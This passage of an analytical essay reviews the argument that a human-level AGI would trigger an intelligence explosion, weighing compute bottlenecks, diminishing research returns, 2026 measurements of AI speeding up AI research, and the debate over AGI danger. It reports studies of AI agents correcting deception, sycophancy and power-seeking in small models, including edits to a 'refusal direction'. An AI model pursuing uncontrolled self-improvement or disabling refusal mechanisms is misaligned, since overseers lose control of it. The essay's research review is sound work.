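At σ = 1 the formula becomes √(K × L). Suppose that a company keeps the same amount of compute but has 1,000 times as much research labour:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Rise in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2-fold |
| 1 | about 32-fold |
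| 2 | about 266-fold |

At 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could not more than double the output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which row describes real AI companies. They model an explosion in software alone, with a fixed number of chips and AI that can do everything human researchers do. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, who then improve the algorithms further. The rate of improvement is proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of the algorithms and F is the research effort from combining labour and compute. The exponent φ determines whether better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work.

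If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, the shortage of compute limits how large F can get, so φ alone must exceed 1. Improvements would have to make further improvements so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

They estimate σ from how companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if companies responded by greatly increasing their compute per employee, compute must be easy to substitute for researchers. The 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese company DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024.

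When Whitfill and Wu count raw compute, they estimate σ at 2.58, which would mean about a 330-fold rise in output in the example above. They then count the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments take more compute as models grow, so falling chip prices don't make them cheaper. On this count σ is about −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

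The two answers differ widely, and which is right depends largely on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Neither estimate is reliable. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assume that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments each company could run constant, and they acknowledge that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. The higher estimate is sensitive to how they calculate the price of compute, and one alternative lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

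A compute bottleneck would also weaken the 2011 essay's argument less than it would weaken the case for an explosion in software alone. Loosemore and Goertzel expect an AGI's owners to keep buying hardware, and they set no deadline. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate it would grow a thousandfold in just under six years, though the companies would have to pay for the chips.

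### Do good ideas get harder to find?

Even with plenty of compute, researchers may run out of easy discoveries. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond, where the first fish are easy to catch and the rest are warier and swim deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount, adjusted for inflation, produced less than one. Chipmakers kept transistor numbers doubling at a regular pace from 1971 to 2014 only by spending vastly more on research, because the productivity of that research fell 18-fold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, since the difficulty lies in the subject and not in the people who study it. Even a slow decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

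Thorstad's main targets are Bostrom and David Chalmers. Chalmers holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and supports this by comparing what Alan Turing designed with what an average person could design. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that the pattern would last. He cites Loosemore and Goertzel only for the size of the explosion they describe, and his argument applies less well to them because he disputes that growth would accelerate for a long period, while they would count a climb to 1,000H as an explosion even if it took a century.

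The best reply to Thorstad is that progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. His figures show how much a fixed amount of research achieves, but AI could keep increasing the amount of research done. A better AI can help design its successor, unlike a better drug, which doesn't help chemists find the next one.

Cunningham and colleagues express this as a sum. If algorithms become 1% better, this might directly raise the yearly amount of improvement by only 0.4%, because the easiest ideas have already been found. But better algorithms also make AI researchers more capable, which might add another 0.7%. The total of 1.1% is more than the original 1%, so progress speeds up. If the AI researchers added only 0.5%, the total would be 0.9% and progress would gradually slow. Thorstad is right that defenders of an explosion have to show this feedback is strong enough. But his examples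 can't show that it is too weak, because they come from industries where the feedback was small or absent.

### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

There are many credible claims that AI is speeding up progress in algorithms, but it is hard to tell by how much, as METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, points out. Evidence from ordinary software development suggests caution. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. They attribute the gap to the human work still needed to review, test and release code, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between that work and AI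 output. If the two are weighted equally, 1,000 times as much AI output would raise total output by only about 26%.

The study shows how much a speedup can shrink before it reaches the finished product, but its figures don't carry over directly to AI research, because releasing software is different from making a discovery. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, also notes that the figure for releases leaves out the most independent AI agents, which cannot release software themselves. More importantly, the bottleneck was human reviewing and testing, which an AGI of the kind that Loosemore and Goertzel assume could also do, though it would still need compute.

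Evidence from one AI company suggests a larger gain. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumes that the staff used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not sped up the other half. In the simplest model, each researcher's output then rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI may write longer or less useful code.

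Research speeds up less than researchers do, because it also needs compute. Kwa's formula raises the researchers' speedup to the power of 0.55, so a 2.8-fold gain for researchers makes research about 1.8 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the acceleration was "well short of" a lasting doubling. By the same formula, researchers who thought 1,000 times faster but had no more compute would speed up research only about 45-fold. The formula may not hold so far beyond present experience, but it gives an idea of how much of the essay's thousandfold speedup could be lost while waiting for experiments.

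Workers' own reports are harder to trust. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. But in an earlier METR experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, although it had slowed them by about 20%.

Cunningham and colleagues made the most recent overall estimate in September 2026. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They calculate that for progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the first coding agents appeared. That is too low for self-sustaining acceleration, but the gain has been rising, and they don't rule out such acceleration in the near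 future. Their condition is stricter than the essay's, because Loosemore and Goertzel expect investors to keep paying for more hardware.

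## How was the essay received, and does its starting assumption hold?

The whole argument depends on an AI that can do AI research as well as a capable human. Loosemore and Goertzel spend little time defending that assumption, perhaps because their circle already accepted the idea. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, a debate about the future of AGI (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel listed the essay among his recent "unexciting to Singularitarians" writing. Singularitarians expect AI to transform the world in a technological singularity, and most of them already thought an intelligence explosion likely. Other readers questioned both the assumption and the word "explosion".

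### How fast is explosive?

Peter Bishop, a professional futurist, wrote the commentary printed with Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter and left the technical details to others. He looks for the assumptions behind a forecast and asks whether the alternatives to them are plausible. Each plausible alternative supports its own scenario, and he sees no need to decide which is correct. This is a sensible way to prepare for several futures, but it can't determine whether one of them is probable.

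Bishop thinks an AGI would probably lead to further development, but he doesn't know whether that development would be explosive. Humans would already have created one intelligent device, so he finds it hard to argue that the AGI would be the last one ever invented. However, Loosemore and Goertzel never say exactly how fast progress must be to count as explosive, and the only precedent, humans creating an AGI, will have taken some 50,000 years. Bishop thinks it "quite a stretch" to go from there to 100H in a short time.

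The complaint about the definition is fair, since Loosemore and Goertzel would count even a century-long rise in intelligence as an explosion. But the 50,000 years are a poor guide, because nobody seriously tried to build an AI, or had a computer to build it with, until the middle of the twentieth century. The figure also describes how long humans need to create an intelligence, while the essay is about how long an AGI would need, with faster hardware and as many copies of itself as its owners could afford.

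Bishop also objects that the early part of the chapter treats the AGI as a single machine, when several AGIs would more probably work as a team. He acknowledges that the passage on bandwidth allows for this. The chapter's reply on hardware goes further, because it relies on copying one trained AGI to make a community of experts. Bishop is right about the emphasis of the opening pages, but his objection doesn't change the argument.

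The introductory overview of *Singularity Hypotheses*, which three of the book's editors wrote with David Pearce, makes the explosion sound much faster than Loosemore and Goertzel do. It cites their chapter for a hard takeoff (a very fast passage from human-level to far superhuman AI) that "may take a few hours". Their fastest case allows two months for the first doubling alone. The overview also describes an intelligence explosion as a "runaway reaction" in which each generation of minds appears faster than the one before, so a steady climb over a century would not qualify.

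The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045. Reviewing Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) later expected the gap to be "significantly less than 16 years" and agreed with Bostrom that years were more likely than decades. He gave no calculation and presented the estimate as something he tended to think. If the singularity requires 1,000H, ten doublings would have to fit into that time, averaging less than 19 months each. The essay's slow case, in which the first doubling takes five years, would then be possible only if the other nine averaged less than 15 months each.

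### Confident about the explosion, doubtful about the danger

Goertzel argued confidently in the essay that an intelligence explosion was probable, but the prospect did not alarm him. In the 2012 dialogue he attacked what he called the "Scary Idea", the view that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of how to keep it friendly is almost certain to destroy humanity. He associated this view with the Singularity Institute, a non-profit for AGI safety research that Luke Muehlhauser then ran.

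According to Goertzel, the institute's usual argument was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost never be friendly to humans. He answered that nobody proposes to build a random mind. Developers could give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like way of thinking, then raise it carefully. Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea, at least not to his satisfaction.

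By 2015 Goertzel thought that the case made by Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had led the founding of the institute, had some logical foundation but was "often presented in an exaggerated way". In his view, the two men showed that terrible outcomes were possible and then often talked as if they had shown them to be likely. He also thought they treated the dangers of reward-maximising AI as dangers of AI in general.

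Goertzel held his opponents to a stricter standard than he and Loosemore had met. He told Muehlhauser that he didn't "feel confident making any assertions" about a real system vastly more intelligent than himself, because there were too many unknowns. That is compatible with the joint essay, in which he and Loosemore argue from general considerations that such systems will very probably follow once a human-level AGI exists, since predicting that people will build a more capable machine takes less knowledge than predicting what it will do. But if people need a rigorous argument before they can state the Scary Idea with confidence, they need one for the intelligence explosion too. Goertzel seems not to have felt that need, since he said that David Chalmers's philosophical defence of the singularity had "carefully formulated something that seemed obviously true".

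### Does the essay assume its conclusion?

A commenter on the LessWrong thread *[link] Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* complained that nobody can argue with Loosemore and Goertzel because "they just assume all necessary presuppositions". In the commenter's view, they assume an AGI that runs on a digital computer, can handle the complexity of its own design and never meets diminishing returns.

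The last of these charges is unfair, because Loosemore and Goertzel allow that depth of thought may have limits nobody yet understands. They do assume an AGI that can understand its own design, but they say so openly. The charge is strongest if that condition is carelessly read to mean that the AGI finds a large improvement to its design whenever it looks for one, because the premise then already includes the explosion. For the argument to prove anything, the condition has to mean only that the AGI is as good at AI research as a capable human, who may work for years and find little.

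Another commenter in the thread suggested that even a very intelligent AGI might discover little, because much human progress comes from luck, and the noise and distraction of the human brain lead people down paths that a perfectly rational agent would never take. Someone replied that a rational agent would wander too if wandering helped, but also saw a possible bottleneck that the essay had missed. Useful improvements might be so rare among all possible designs that no search method could find them reliably.

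### What an AI has to understand

Bishop's most important objection is that people might create an AGI without understanding it. Humans don't understand their own design, and an AGI might not understand its own either. His example is the neural network, which learns from data instead of following a program that someone wrote. He considers it "literally impossible" to understand why such a network makes the judgments it does.

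Loosemore and Goertzel argued that an AGI should be able to understand its own design. They reasoned that some humans will be able to understand AGI design by the time an AGI exists, so an AGI with human abilities should be able to understand it too. Bishop's example is a real problem for this argument. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, and the people who build them can explain only part of what happens inside.

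Whether the difficulty matters depends on what "understanding its own design" means. It could mean understanding what a trained network has learned, by tracing how billions of numbers combine to produce a particular answer. It could also mean knowing the network's architecture, data and training method well enough to find changes that produce a better one. The argument requires only the second kind of understanding. AI companies have made a series of better models while understanding rather little of what any of them had learned, and an AI as good as their researchers could do the same. It could design a successor instead of changing itself.

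An AI without the deeper kind of understanding, which doesn't know how its own network works, can't reliably predict what a change will do. It has to train and test a new version each time, which uses compute. Bishop's objection therefore makes the compute bottleneck more serious, but it doesn't rule out an explosion.

### AI systems as AI researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides direct evidence of how well AI systems can do this work. The study had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever a user believes). For each behaviour, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half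 an hour on one chip, and received a score. The agents' leading methods improved all ten behaviours, including on a test that the agents never saw.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the best of so many also favours lucky scores. In a second, more telling experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The human ideas gave no advantage.

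The experiment also supports Bishop's guess that AGIs would do better in teams. On sycophancy, the five agents closed 23% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read one another's results, but 17% when Chen and colleagues prevented this, though each figure comes from a single run. The agents also used a little of the understanding that Bishop thought impossible. To stop models from obeying disguised harmful requests, they combined further training with edits to the "refusal direction", a pattern inside a network that earlier research had linked to refusing requests.

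The agents also came up with unusual ideas without a noisy brain. Chen and colleagues made two further agents discard any method that an AI judge found too familiar. On sycophancy, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In a broader audit of the models' behaviour, the more novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy.

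In another test, an AI improved a model slightly more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 (156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index) work on an early version of Opus 4.8 (158). In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and raised the early version's behaviour score to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. The test resembles the essay's picture of one AI working on the next, but Sonnet 5 could only write training data, not invent training methods, and it improved the other model's behaviour, not its intelligence.

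A computer could score all these tasks. AI models do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree 77% of the time.

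That gap is less certain than it looks. The margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, and researchers found the judgments hard too. Before they discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%. The 77% figure applies to pairs chosen because a researcher felt strongly and scored one proposal much higher than the other.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) also finds that AI lacks judgment. It compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human researchers published in 2026 in four areas of computer science. The AI agents were better at finding the directions a field was taking than at turning them into the concrete approaches that people went on to pursue. But the test measures agreement with human researchers, so an AI would get no credit for an idea that was better than anything they published.

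The best models can beat experts once someone has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design a series of experiments and draw conclusions from them, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempts and used compute 2.3 times as efficiently (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). This matters for the compute bottleneck because halving the number of experiments needed is as useful as doubling the number of chips. The compute efficiency of leading models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but progress in their final scores has not sped up.

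Broader tests suggest that AI can't yet replace human researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the capabilities index. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

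Even so, people working with AI are getting faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study was a pilot with a single task, and it shows the gain from a better assistant with a human still in charge.

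### A start without a date

In the essay, the explosion begins on the day a qualified AGI starts work at a research laboratory. The evidence from 2026 makes such a day hard to identify, because AI systems are already well above 1H at some parts of a researcher's job and below it at others. They beat experts at designing some experiments but do only slightly better than chance at choosing between proposals.

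Public claims about AGI have been no more precise. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived" with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Test results can also depend on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

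If the start is gradual, AI can speed up AI research before any system meets the essay's condition, so some of the feedback that Loosemore and Goertzel expect after the first AGI comes before it. But until AI can do the last part of the job, human researchers still have to do it, which limits the overall pace of research. If that part is judging which research is worth doing, the first AI to meet the condition may already be far better than humans at coding and running experiments. It would then begin above 1H in most respects, and the next doubling might come quickly. The explosion would still take years longer if dated from the first useful AI research assistants than if dated from the first AI that could do the whole job.
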